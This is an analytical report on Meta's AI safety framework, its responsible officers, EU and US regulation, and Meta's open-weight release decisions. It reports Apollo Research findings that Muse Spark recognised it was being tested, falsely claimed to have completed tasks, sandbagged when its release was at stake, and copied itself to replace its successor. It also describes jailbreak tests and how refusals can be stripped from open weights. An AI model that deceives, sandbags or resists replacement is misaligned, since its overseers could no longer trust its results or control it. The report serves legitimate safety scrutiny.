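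Congress does not appear to have passed either draft by early December 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. The next Congress may want a different bill.

### If a company abolishes a named post

Suppose a company's framework promises that its head of model risk will review the test results before every release. In March 2027 the company abolishes the post in a reorganization. (Meta has had named posts to lose since April 2026, when its second version identified responsible officers.) The company's duties depend on where it operates and what it has signed:

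| Law | What the company must provide | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if it materially changes its framework | The new framework and a justification | The public, on its website | Within 30 days of the change |
| RAISE Act | Probably the same | The public, under the New York office's supervision | Probably the same |
| AI Act, if it signed the Code | The full updated framework, with an account of what changed and why | The AI Office | Within five business days of confirming the update |
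| AI Act, if it did not sign | Nothing automatically, but it must answer formal questions | The AI Office | By the deadline in the request |

In California, much depends on whether the change is "material", which SB 53 does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). The company can argue that it has changed only a title if it assigns the same review to another executive with equal authority, but that argument is very weak if nobody does the review anymore.

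The company could also leave the old framework on its website without disclosing the change. It would not have modified the document, so the 30-day period might never start. But it would break its own framework the next time it released a model without the promised review, and any claim to be following the framework could be misleading. If someone notices, keeping quiet is therefore legally riskier than publishing the change.

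A company that had promised only a review by "a leadership team" could abolish the same job, keep its framework unchanged and probably owe the public no explanation. Unfortunately, SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about who does what. The New York office could reduce the problem by requiring more detail.

In Europe, a signatory would have to reassign the responsibility, and reassess its framework if losing the post seriously weakened the framework. But Samwald and colleagues count the five-day period from when the company confirms an updated framework, so the AI Office might not learn of the vacancy for some time. British nuclear operators must analyze a reorganization before it happens, but neither the Code's notification rule nor SB 53's publication rule requires the company to do so.

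### What regulators have done so far

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as planned, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Omnibus, an EU package, postponed separate rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, possibly including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

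The Commission can now demand information, test models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $200 billion in annual revenue, roughly Meta's size, 3% would be $6 billion, which is 6,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received them but would not name the companies. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Meta did not immediately reply when asked whether it was one of them. Virkkunen said the requests included questions about model theft, access for outside evaluators and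 monitoring after release, but she did not mention questions about who held safety posts. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. Uuk also summarized an open letter from civil society groups, who warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and wanted the EU to be able to verify them.

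As of early December 2026, no fine, order or formal finding against Meta under the AI Act's model rules or SB 53 had become public. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. The lack of public action is only weak evidence that Meta has complied, because much of the process is confidential. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and the attorney general's annual summaries of them, which start in 2027, will be anonymous.

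Any EU case could also come years after the decision it concerns. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If Meta keeps reorganizing at its recent pace, the executives who approved a model in 2026 might have left long before anyone asked them to explain the decision.

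## April 2026: the second version names two responsible officers

In April 2026, Meta replaced version 1.1 with version 2, renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and for the first time published the job titles of the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework's change log dates version 2 to April 7. Meta announced it on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same day it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs.

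### What each officer does

Under section 2.3 of the framework, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and putting safeguards in place, and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries it out. Alexandr Wang had been Chief AI Officer for nine months by April 2026. The Director is responsible for risk assessments, safeguards and updates to the framework, and for the preparedness reports in which Meta explains its tests and its reasons for each frontier release. The Director also reports on the risks of models that Meta uses internally.

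The Chief AI Officer must make sure the Director has enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. Testing competes with training for chips, so a Director who can't get time on them now has a published promise to cite. But Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the laboratory that uses the same chips for training.

Together, the officers assign a model's risk threshold after tests on a version without safeguards, and confirm each new version of the framework. Meta promised to update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it isn't being followed.

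Meta gave the two officers' titles but not their names. Wang's appointment was public, but the framework does not identify the Director, name a deputy for either officer or explain what happens if either post is vacant.

### Two clauses about approval

Two passages in version 2 conflict on who may approve a release. In section 2.1.3, Meta wrote that "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. In section 2.3, a release follows consultation with the relevant teams and needs "the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The difference shows when the two officers disagree:

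| Chief AI Officer | Director | Under section 2.1.3 | Under section 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Release | Release |
| Approves | Objects | Release possible | Release possible |
| Objects | Approves | Release possible | No release |
| Objects | Objects | No release | No release |

Perhaps Meta meant that either officer can order more work but only the Chief AI Officer can give final approval. Or it may have wanted to let the Director approve minor releases or act while Wang was away. The case in the third row is unlikely to cause much trouble, because a Director would rarely release a model over a supervisor's objection.

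The second row, in which Wang wants to release a model and the Director objects, matters more for safety. Neither clause lets the Director stop him. The Director has more influence earlier, when the two officers assign the threshold, because a "high" rating requires Meta to add safeguards and show that they work. Meta did not say which rating stands if one officer thinks the risk is high and the other thinks it is moderate. If the higher rating applied, the Director would have something close to a veto.

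### The four jobs in version 2

Version 2 fills in more of the four jobs than version 1.1 did:

| Job | Who does it | What Meta left open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The Director prepares updates and both officers confirm them | What happens if they disagree |
| Running the tests | The Director is responsible | Which staff do the testing |
| Approving the release | The Chief AI Officer, although one clause also allows the Director to | Who acts if the post is vacant |
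| Checking the approver | An internal governance function and the board, in general terms | Whether either examines individual releases |

The first three rows are a clear improvement. If the Director resigns, outsiders can now ask who is doing the job, and if Meta abolishes the post, it has to amend the framework or break it. The fourth row is still weak.

### The builder as approver

Wang approves models that his own laboratory trains. He leads both TBD Lab and the wider division, which Fortune (2025) described as having thousands of engineers, scientists and product staff, and Zuckerberg hired him to catch up with Meta's rivals. Under version 2, he also supervises the officer who tests the models, confirms rule changes and receives reports of violations. George Baber was in a similar position on the Nimrod, where he was responsible for safety as well as a schedule. The EU's Code of Practice,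 which Meta did not sign, would assign the monitoring to an executive who runs neither research nor products.

Meta has reasonable grounds for letting Wang stop a model, but they don't explain why the Director shouldn't be able to stop one too. As head of the laboratory, Wang can stop a training run, whereas a safety officer with no power over the laboratory may be able to do little more than give advice. Wang also could not blame a committee for a bad release.

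One of the safeguards Meta described is managing risk through "lines of defense", a common corporate arrangement in which the teams doing the work manage their own risks (the first line), a separate risk or compliance group monitors them (the second), and internal auditors check both (the third). Meta did not say which line the Director belongs to, but the Director reports to the executive in charge of building models, so the role looks more like part of the first line than the second.

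Another safeguard is the internal governance function, which periodically reviews Meta's risk management and provides "compliance oversight for product teams". Meta promised the function enough access and resources. It is unclear whom the function reports to, whether it can delay a launch, or whether its oversight extends to the laboratory that trains the models. Meta also pointed to its mandatory review of new launches, presumably the Risk Review program, in which AI now does most of the first checks.

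The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", which is broad enough to include the framework. But Meta did not assign the framework to a board committee or promise that board members would see a model's rating before release. The Director's job also lacks the protection that the FTC's order gives the chief privacy officer for product, so Wang could apparently replace the Director on his own.

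Employees are the other check. Suppose a tester believes that Wang approved a model before her team had finished testing its safeguards. Under a protocol that Meta was still developing, she could report this confidentially or anonymously, and the company would protect her from retaliation if she acted in good faith. Her report would go to the internal governance function, the Director and Wang. Wang could not quietly bury it, because two others would have it. But he would be reading a complaint about himself, and if only four people had worked on those tests, he might guess who wrote it. Meta could fix this by sending complaints about either officer to the board. (California's SB 53 may also let her go to the state attorney general.)

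Two other provisions of the framework may restrain Wang more than the governance clauses do. Meta withholds some of its safety tests from the teams that train the model, so those teams can't tune it to pass them. It also published numerical limits for some risks and promised to publish the results. If Wang approved a model that exceeded one of those limits, he would have to explain his decision publicly or leave the result out of a report that other staff had helped write.

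### A lower bar for high risk

A model now reaches the high threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor in the outcome. A rival's equally dangerous model is no longer an obvious excuse, since both models can be material factors. A model is critical if further development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if its release would "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned release. The "uniquely enable" test remains only in that second condition.

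Meta also made the cyber scenarios easier to meet. The attack on a corporate network no longer has to be fully automated, and the victim needs only the security typical of similar organizations. The baseline is now what attackers could do, at the same cost or speed, without frontier AI, which should keep it from rising each time a company releases a better model. But Meta did not apply this change to its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has access to "existing AI models".

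The definition of a frontier model is also broader. It covers a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or one likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than either Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. A model like Llama 4, which Meta might have treated as exempt under version 1.1, would now count if it was likely to be more dangerous than Meta's previous one.

### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

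Meta made the higher ratings easier to reach but softened their consequences. The measure for critical-risk models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

For high-risk models, this is mostly a change of wording. Version 1.1 already allowed a release once Meta had reduced the risk to moderate, and version 2 has the same condition. The change for critical models is larger. Development may continue if Meta has finished its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The framework's summary table is looser, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".

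A company that applied the stricter condition honestly would still have to stop whenever it lacked good safeguards. But the executive judging those safeguards would also be trying to finish the model. Meta wrote that the security a critical model requires is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because so many people need access to a model while they are working on it.

### Loss of control and public reports

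Version 2 adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. This answers the Center for AI Policy's complaint that version 1.1 covered only misuse by people. Meta concentrated on its ability to evaluate a model before release and monitor it in use, both of which would have to fail before the model could cause harm on its own. It did not try to list every way such harm might happen.

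The tests again have two stages. In the first, Meta checks whether a model can, for example, consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or pursue a conflicting side task without doing the main one much worse. A model that shows any of these abilities goes on to harder tests, such as research work typical of a senior engineer at Meta. The framework also sets limits on behavior. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, a model should score at least 40% for honesty. On Agentic Misalignment, a test in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal only by doing harm, it should do harm in at most 50% of cases. Meta described these limits as illustrative and open to revision, and they apply only once a model has certain abilities.

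Meta promised a preparedness report for every frontier release, whether or not it publishes the weights. Each report should include the risk ratings, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. Meta may leave out trade secrets but should explain why it removed information, as far as it safely can. If it later publishes the weights of a closed model, it has to update the report. Meta also promised to publish a "model spec" describing how each model should behave, including that it should accept being shut down, and to publish tests of how well the model follows the spec.

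### The cyber rule, with numbers

The cyber tests begin with simple hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a single weakly defended machine or find a hidden piece of text. Meta scores them by "pass@10", the chance that the model solves a puzzle at least once in ten independent tries. This measure is generous, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each try has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

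The line is 75% in any category. Suppose a model scores 80% on attacks against websites and 50% in every other category. The rule then works as follows:

1. The model has passed the line in one category, so Meta rates it "high" provisionally and may not release it in the planned form.
2. Testers give it harder tasks, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defenses or exploiting a serious flaw in a large, real program.
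3. If it completes one of the network attacks from start to finish without setting off an alarm, the "high" rating stands. A working attack on a critical flaw in popular software has the same effect.
4. If it can't do anything comparable, Meta can lower the rating to moderate and release it.

Had the model scored 70% on websites, Meta would have rated it moderate without the harder tests. (One sentence in the framework garbles the rule by sending models "below" the threshold to the harder tests, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.)

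This is much better than version 1.1, which had no numerical threshold, because people under pressure to launch can't easily turn a score of 80% into 74%. Meta still has some discretion, since it has no fixed list of puzzles and choosing harder ones would lower the score. The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For open weights, testers must try further training to bring out more of the model's abilities, so the same model could be rated moderate for use in Meta's own app and high if offered as a download.

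### The refusal criteria for biology

Meta can still release a model that is high risk for biological weapons if the finished product reliably refuses dangerous requests. In Meta's example, the product must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions about dangerous biology, and at least 40% of the time when testers use common tricks to get around its safeguards.

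The version of BioTIER that Meta used has 501 questions. A product could give unsafe answers to 100 of them, or to 300 under attack, and still meet the criteria. That seems very lenient for information that might help someone make a biological weapon, since an attacker can keep asking. Meta wrote that it might set stricter criteria for more capable models or riskier releases, and it uses other defenses, such as monitoring for persistent misuse. But the published criteria are loose enough that the decision depends heavily on the officers' judgment.

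### Muse Spark's ratings

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under version 2. Meta offered it only inside its own products and did not publish the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains the full results and is dated April 28, 20 days after the launch. Meta discussed the report in its April 8 announcement, but it is unclear whether an earlier edition was public then.

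| Risk area | Before safeguards | At release |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

For chemistry and biology, Meta worked with the company Faculty to design tests around the steps where a real attacker would be most likely to fail. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points. A version of Muse Spark with most of its safety training removed reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning and avoiding detection. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack.

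The best open-weight model in the comparison did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12. So under version 1.1, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what attackers could already download. Under version 2, Meta rated the model high, which suggests the new wording made a practical difference.

After Meta added safeguards, the finished product refused 98% of the BioTIER questions and at least 92% under each of five standard attacks, far above the minimum. But those attacks used fixed templates. In a separate test of 202 varied harmful requests, Meta used an AI attacker that changed its approach over several turns. By the end of that test, the product had given harmful help on 52% of the requests, down from 63% before a late change to its instructions. Meta assumed more direct access to the model than ordinary users had, and the requests weren't specifically about biology, but the result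 is still a reason for caution about the 98% figure. Meta plans to add adaptive attacks to its biology tests.

It also postponed a full assessment of the third biological outcome, new weapons developed by highly skilled groups, until a future release called for one. It did not test what attackers could do by training the model further, because they would not have the weights.

### How the cyber rule worked in practice

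Muse Spark scored above the 75% line overall, with 79.0% on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 86.4% on a larger set of 198. But the line applies to each category separately, and category scores for the larger set can be calculated from the number of puzzles solved in each. Muse Spark solved 92% of the puzzles in each of cryptography and reverse engineering, 88% in forensics, 82% in web security and 100% in the miscellaneous category. It fell below the line only in "pwn", which involves exploiting flaws in running programs, where it solved 67%.

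The model therefore needed the harder tests. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave it 27 tasks that each required a single attacking skill, and the model solved 19. Irregular then asked it to carry out ten complete attacks across several machines. The model had 20 tries at each attack and completed none, usually because it could not move from the first machine to the next. On that basis, Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate.

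This follows the framework's example of a high-risk model, which carries out a whole attack. A stricter reviewer might have hesitated, because the harder tests also include automating any single step that holds attackers back. Muse Spark solved 12 of 16 tasks on installing malicious software and evading defenses, and Meta acknowledged that reliable help with individual steps could matter to attackers who can do the rest themselves. The rating depends on whether those steps were bottlenecks, and outsiders can't judge that from the published results.

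### A narrow pass on harmful behavior

Meta found that Muse Spark lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. For instance, it earned a medal-level score on a set of difficult machine learning tasks 15.8% of the time, below the 60% at which Meta would become concerned. It also scored 89.1% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, above the minimum of 40%.

Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, just under the limit of 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 52.5%, so the true rate could be over the limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions in the same test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took one in about 51% of cases. Meta pointed out that the scenarios leave the model no ethical way to protect its goal and that Muse Spark wasn't free to act on its own in Meta's products. The limit may not have applied, since the model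 lacked the relevant abilities. But Fortune reported that Meta was using Muse Spark to test a design for larger models, which could have those abilities.

Meta was more confident in its April 8 announcement than in its full report. In the announcement, it wrote that its evaluations "confirm" the model lacked the autonomy to pose these risks. In the report, it acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its test results look credible, and that behavioral tests alone could not rule this out.

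### What Apollo Research found

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, independently examined Muse Spark. The main finding listed in its *Scheming research* was that the model had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had observed. Muse Spark often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Sometimes it named Apollo, and it explained that it was behaving well because this was a safety test.

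According to Meta, Apollo found that Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of cases on average, and in 30% of cases when given an impossible coding task, which it falsely claimed to have completed. When Apollo told the model that its score would affect whether it was released, it underperformed 32% of the time. In scenarios with strong incentives, it often copied itself to another server and replaced its intended successor. Meta considered the self-copying scenarios too simple and artificial to reveal much about real-world risk. The covert behavior is harder to dismiss, because in those tests Apollo gave the model goals without pressing it to pursue them at all costs.

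Evaluation awareness makes good results less reassuring, because a model might behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking. Apollo told Meta that this posed "significant challenges" for interpreting Apollo's findings. Meta looked for the effect in 20 of its own tests and found a statistically significant difference in three, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or affected the launch decision. Meta also found that Muse Spark suspected a test in nearly a fifth of samples from public benchmarks, but in 2% or less of samples from Meta's internal tests. The model may have read about the public benchmarks during training.

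This probably matters least for the biological rating. Meta had already rated Muse Spark high there, and it specifically checked whether the model was hiding its abilities in chemistry and biology. It checked less for this in hacking, so the moderate cyber rating has weaker support.

### Who approved Muse Spark

Meta identified the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the "key decision-makers" for the model's risk thresholds. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with sign-off on the thresholds. But Meta did not specify in the report who approved the release itself. Wang presumably did, since section 2.3 requires his approval, but Meta also did not specify which of the two conflicting clauses it followed.

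Meta also did not mention any role for the board or the internal governance function in its account of the decision, or say whether anyone had objected. The governance account takes up less than a page of a report more than 150 pages long. This is thin, given that Meta had promised that preparedness reports would "detail" the internal process behind each release, and especially compared with the detail it gave about the tests.

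The report gives more detail about the testers. Its listed authors are Meta Superintelligence Labs' Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team and an AI security team. The contact is Summer Yue, who had joined from Scale AI to work on safety, though the report does not give her title. If Meta made another round of cuts, outsiders could ask about a specific testing team and would know that it belonged to Wang's division. They had no such team to ask about during the October 2025 cuts.

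Meta also gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of users before the final decision, after a preliminary assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards already on. Version 2 allows this but doesn't make clear who approves such trials. In June, Meta released a more powerful mode in which several AI agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* kept the same risk thresholds.

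### Outside views of version 2

Outside reviewers have paid much more attention to Muse Spark than to the text of version 2. By early December 2026, no one had published a detailed score of version 2 comparable to SaferAI's assessment of version 1.1. Version 2 would probably score better on having an executive risk officer, because it creates the Director's post. It might gain less on internal audit and board oversight, because Meta described its internal governance function only briefly and did not assign the framework to a board committee.

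The most relevant outside criticism concerns the evidence that reaches the two officers. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluation awareness undermines safety tests in general, and that more capable models will probably get better at hiding it. It named Muse Spark, along with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among those that had speculated about being tested. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to detect evaluation awareness, but outside evaluators can do that only if the company volunteers access. Wang is probably the Meta executive best placed to grant or refuse it.

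## July 2025 to October 2026: who decides whether weights are released

Before releasing a model's weights, Meta has to decide whether the model would be too dangerous if anyone could download it, and whether it wants to give the model away, which depends on what it hopes to earn from the model and what its rivals are doing. The framework covers only the safety decision, and version 2 put Wang in charge of that in April 2026. Meta's position on the business decision changed several times between July 2025 and October 2026, and it is often unclear who changed it.

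### From open Llama to a closed Muse Spark

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that opening the Llama models would keep Meta from depending on a rival's closed system, and that outside scrutiny would make the models safer. Opening them also cost Meta little, because its business wasn't selling access to models.

At the end of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was more guarded about open release than he had been a year earlier. He wrote in a paper on superintelligence that the technology would bring new safety risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The Decoder inferred that Meta, which had released its Llama models, no longer planned to release its most advanced ones.

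Some of Meta's AI leaders were already considering a closed model for a different reason. The New York Times reported that month that Wang and a few others at MSL had discussed abandoning the delayed Behemoth model, which had performed poorly in internal tests, and building a closed model instead. The talks were preliminary, and Zuckerberg would have had to approve any change. Meta said its position on open source had not changed. But it had lost its lead in open-weight models to the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) called that loss the "real wake-up call".

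Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Addy Osmani, a software engineer outside Meta, guessed that competition, safety and regulation all made the company cautious, and he noted that it hoped to open later versions. It isn't public who made the decision or which reason mattered most.

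According to Meta's safety report on Muse Spark, the testers left out attacks that involve retraining the model, so someone must have decided to keep it closed before testing ended. The testers therefore never assessed an open release. The model might well have failed such an assessment, given its high rating for chemical and biological weapons risk before safeguards.

### August 2026: Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay

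Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta used the larger model to train the smaller one. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard license with few conditions.

Zuckerberg made a bigger promise the same day. According to 鲍's *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he announced in an Instagram video that Meta would let the public download Muse Spark 1.2, then its most powerful model. The Associated Press story *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (ABC News, 2026) mentions only "a way for developers to access" the model. But Wang also said that Meta was preparing to release the weights, so the promise was probably as firm as the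 Chinese report suggests.

Zuckerberg made his fullest recent case for open models in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay he signed that day. He wrote that open models give people power and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. He wanted American open models to be the world's best, but he thought banning foreign ones would not achieve that. Instead, he argued, Washington should remove restrictions on training data that Chinese companies don't face. He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

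His reason for the pause in open releases had changed. In 2025 he had urged care because of safety. In the essay he wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models now that MSL was "up and running", suggesting that the company had paused because it was rebuilding. Both explanations could be true, but finishing the laboratory's hiring would not resolve the safety concerns he had raised in 2025.

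The essay's strongest argument on safety is about computer security. Zuckerberg argued that widely used open-source software becomes more secure because more people look for its flaws. He said companies had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities after incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also expected defenders to have more computing power than attackers and, in some cases, more advanced models. That would be a good argument for openly releasing a company's second-best model while defenders use its best one, though Zuckerberg didn't make that argument.

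He was less convincing on biology. He argued that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He said that if harmful cases began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy", but an adjustment would not affect models whose weights were already published.

Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, and 鲍 wrote that the announcement was also meant to show investors that the money was producing results. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted in the same article, saw a gap in the market because most of Meta's American competitors sold closed models and many developers wanted open ones.

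### October 2026: Muse Wonder stays closed

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, before it had released the weights of version 1.2, and would not say whether it would publish the new weights. Six weeks later, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable models. Developers could use them only through Meta's paid services. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that Meta again did not settle whether it would release the weights.

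Meta settled the matter on October 15, when it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Wang said that "because of both safety and capabilities" Meta would "generally" not open its most powerful models, according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026), which also confirmed that Muse Wonder would stay closed.

By "capabilities," Wang may have meant that a more capable model is more dangerous, in which case he gave the same reason twice, or that the capabilities were worth too much to give away. Meta's sales plans fit the second reading. It was selling access to Muse Wonder through an API (a service that lets other companies' software query the model) and planned to offer the model to subscribers of its Muse assistant first. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that openness didn't threaten Meta's revenue, but by October 2026 that was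 no longer true of its best model.

Constantin pointed out that Zuckerberg had said nearly the opposite five weeks earlier, when he told the Sources podcast that it was dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Zuckerberg was objecting to laboratories that keep a model for themselves, and Meta sells Muse Wonder to anyone who pays. But his essay also praised open source as protection against central control, and Muse Wonder's customers don't have that protection, because Meta can raise the price or withdraw the model.

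Constantin and Kitson (2026) suggested in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the split suits the EU's AI Act, which exempts free and open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption probably explains little of the split, because Wang didn't mention it in the remarks they reported and Muse Spark Open may not qualify. Its license has commercial restrictions, and by a common rule of thumb, a model of its design would pass the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk after training on about 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), a plausible amount for a leading model.

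| Date | Model | Weights | Who announced it | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Behemoth | Unreleased; leaders discussed abandoning it | Nobody; the New York Times reported the talks | A change needed Zuckerberg's approval, reportedly | Poor performance |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta | Not public | None known |
| August 10, 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Meta and Zuckerberg | Not public | Wider access and American competitiveness |
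| August 10, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Promised | Zuckerberg and Wang | Not public | The same |
| September 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided | Meta | Not public | None known |
| October 12–15, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Wang | Not public | "Both safety and capabilities" |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Meta and Wang | Not public | Wider access and American competitiveness |

Zuckerberg and Wang made most of the statements about releasing weights, so one or both of them probably decided whether to release them. But it is unknown whether Wang could release a model's weights against Zuckerberg's wishes, or refuse to release weights that Zuckerberg had already promised.

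### A model can be safe enough to open and still stay closed

The framework sets conditions for releasing a model but never requires Meta to release one. Meta could therefore keep a model's weights closed because it wants to charge for the model, even if the model meets every condition for open release.

Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 to customers, so it must have considered the model safe in that form, but that rating doesn't settle whether the model would be safe as a download. When Meta withholds a model's weights, the model may have failed or passed the tests for an open release, or nobody may have run them, as happened with the first Muse Spark.

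Meta's reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed affects whether it might later release the weights. If the model is closed because it is dangerous, Meta should keep it closed until it has better safeguards or the danger has passed. If Meta kept it closed for the revenue, a strong free model from a Chinese rival could lead the company to reverse its decision within a week, and it would then have to start safety tests for an open release under pressure. Meta could make its reason clear by publishing a second rating for each closed model, showing how it would be rated with open weights. The extra tests would cost money, but Meta would also learn from them how much damage a theft of the weights could do.

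Muse Spark 1.2 raises the opposite problem. Zuckerberg promised an open version in August, and 66 days later, in October, Meta announced that it had met the safety thresholds. Perhaps the main tests were complete before he spoke. If they weren't, Meta's testers were examining a model he had already publicly promised, and anyone who refused to approve it would have had to break that promise. The delay is mildly encouraging, because Meta used at least some of it for more safety training.

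### What testers have to consider when anyone can have the weights

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and usually doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. Someone who has the weights can train the model on examples in which it answers such requests until it stops refusing. In many chat models, they can also do this without training, because refusals depend on a recognizable pattern of internal activity that a small edit to the weights can prevent.

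Reassuring test results for a hosted model may therefore mean little for an open one. In April, for example, Meta found that Muse Spark complied with requests for help with cyberattacks less often than any comparable model. An altered copy could comply far more often, so for an open release testers have to measure what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

The testers also have to consider what the model could learn, since an attacker might train it on specialist papers or records of successful break-ins. They can't try everything, so they have to guess how much effort a serious attacker would make and match it.

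The size of Muse Spark Open deters some amateurs. It uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, but the hardware running it has to hold them all. Meta got it running on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Training it takes much more equipment, but only one skilled person has to remove the refusals, because everybody else can download the result. Modified copies of open models are routine, and most are harmless. *Optime 30B*, already posted by arpecious, carries Muse Glimmer's model card under a new name. There is no sign of anything wrong with it, but it shows how quickly a model starts to circulate under names its developer didn't choose.

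Published weights will also still be available if someone later finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities. A model that barely passes today's tests could fail next year's without having changed, so an open release needs a wider margin.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how another American developer of open models deals with this. The company considers whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for example whether defenders have had time to prepare. It favors releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option the evidence supports. It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they could, removing a model's refusals would expose far fewer dangerous abilities.

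### The safety evidence for Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is the model Zuckerberg promised in August, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear. Some observers thought it was the newer version 1.3, damaged by safety training. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considered a safety-tuned version 1.2 much more likely. If so, the extra training lowered its score by only one point on a widely used index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

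Meta made its safety case in two short paragraphs of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the successor to version 2, found that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement contains no risk ratings or refusal rates and doesn't identify who approved the release. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

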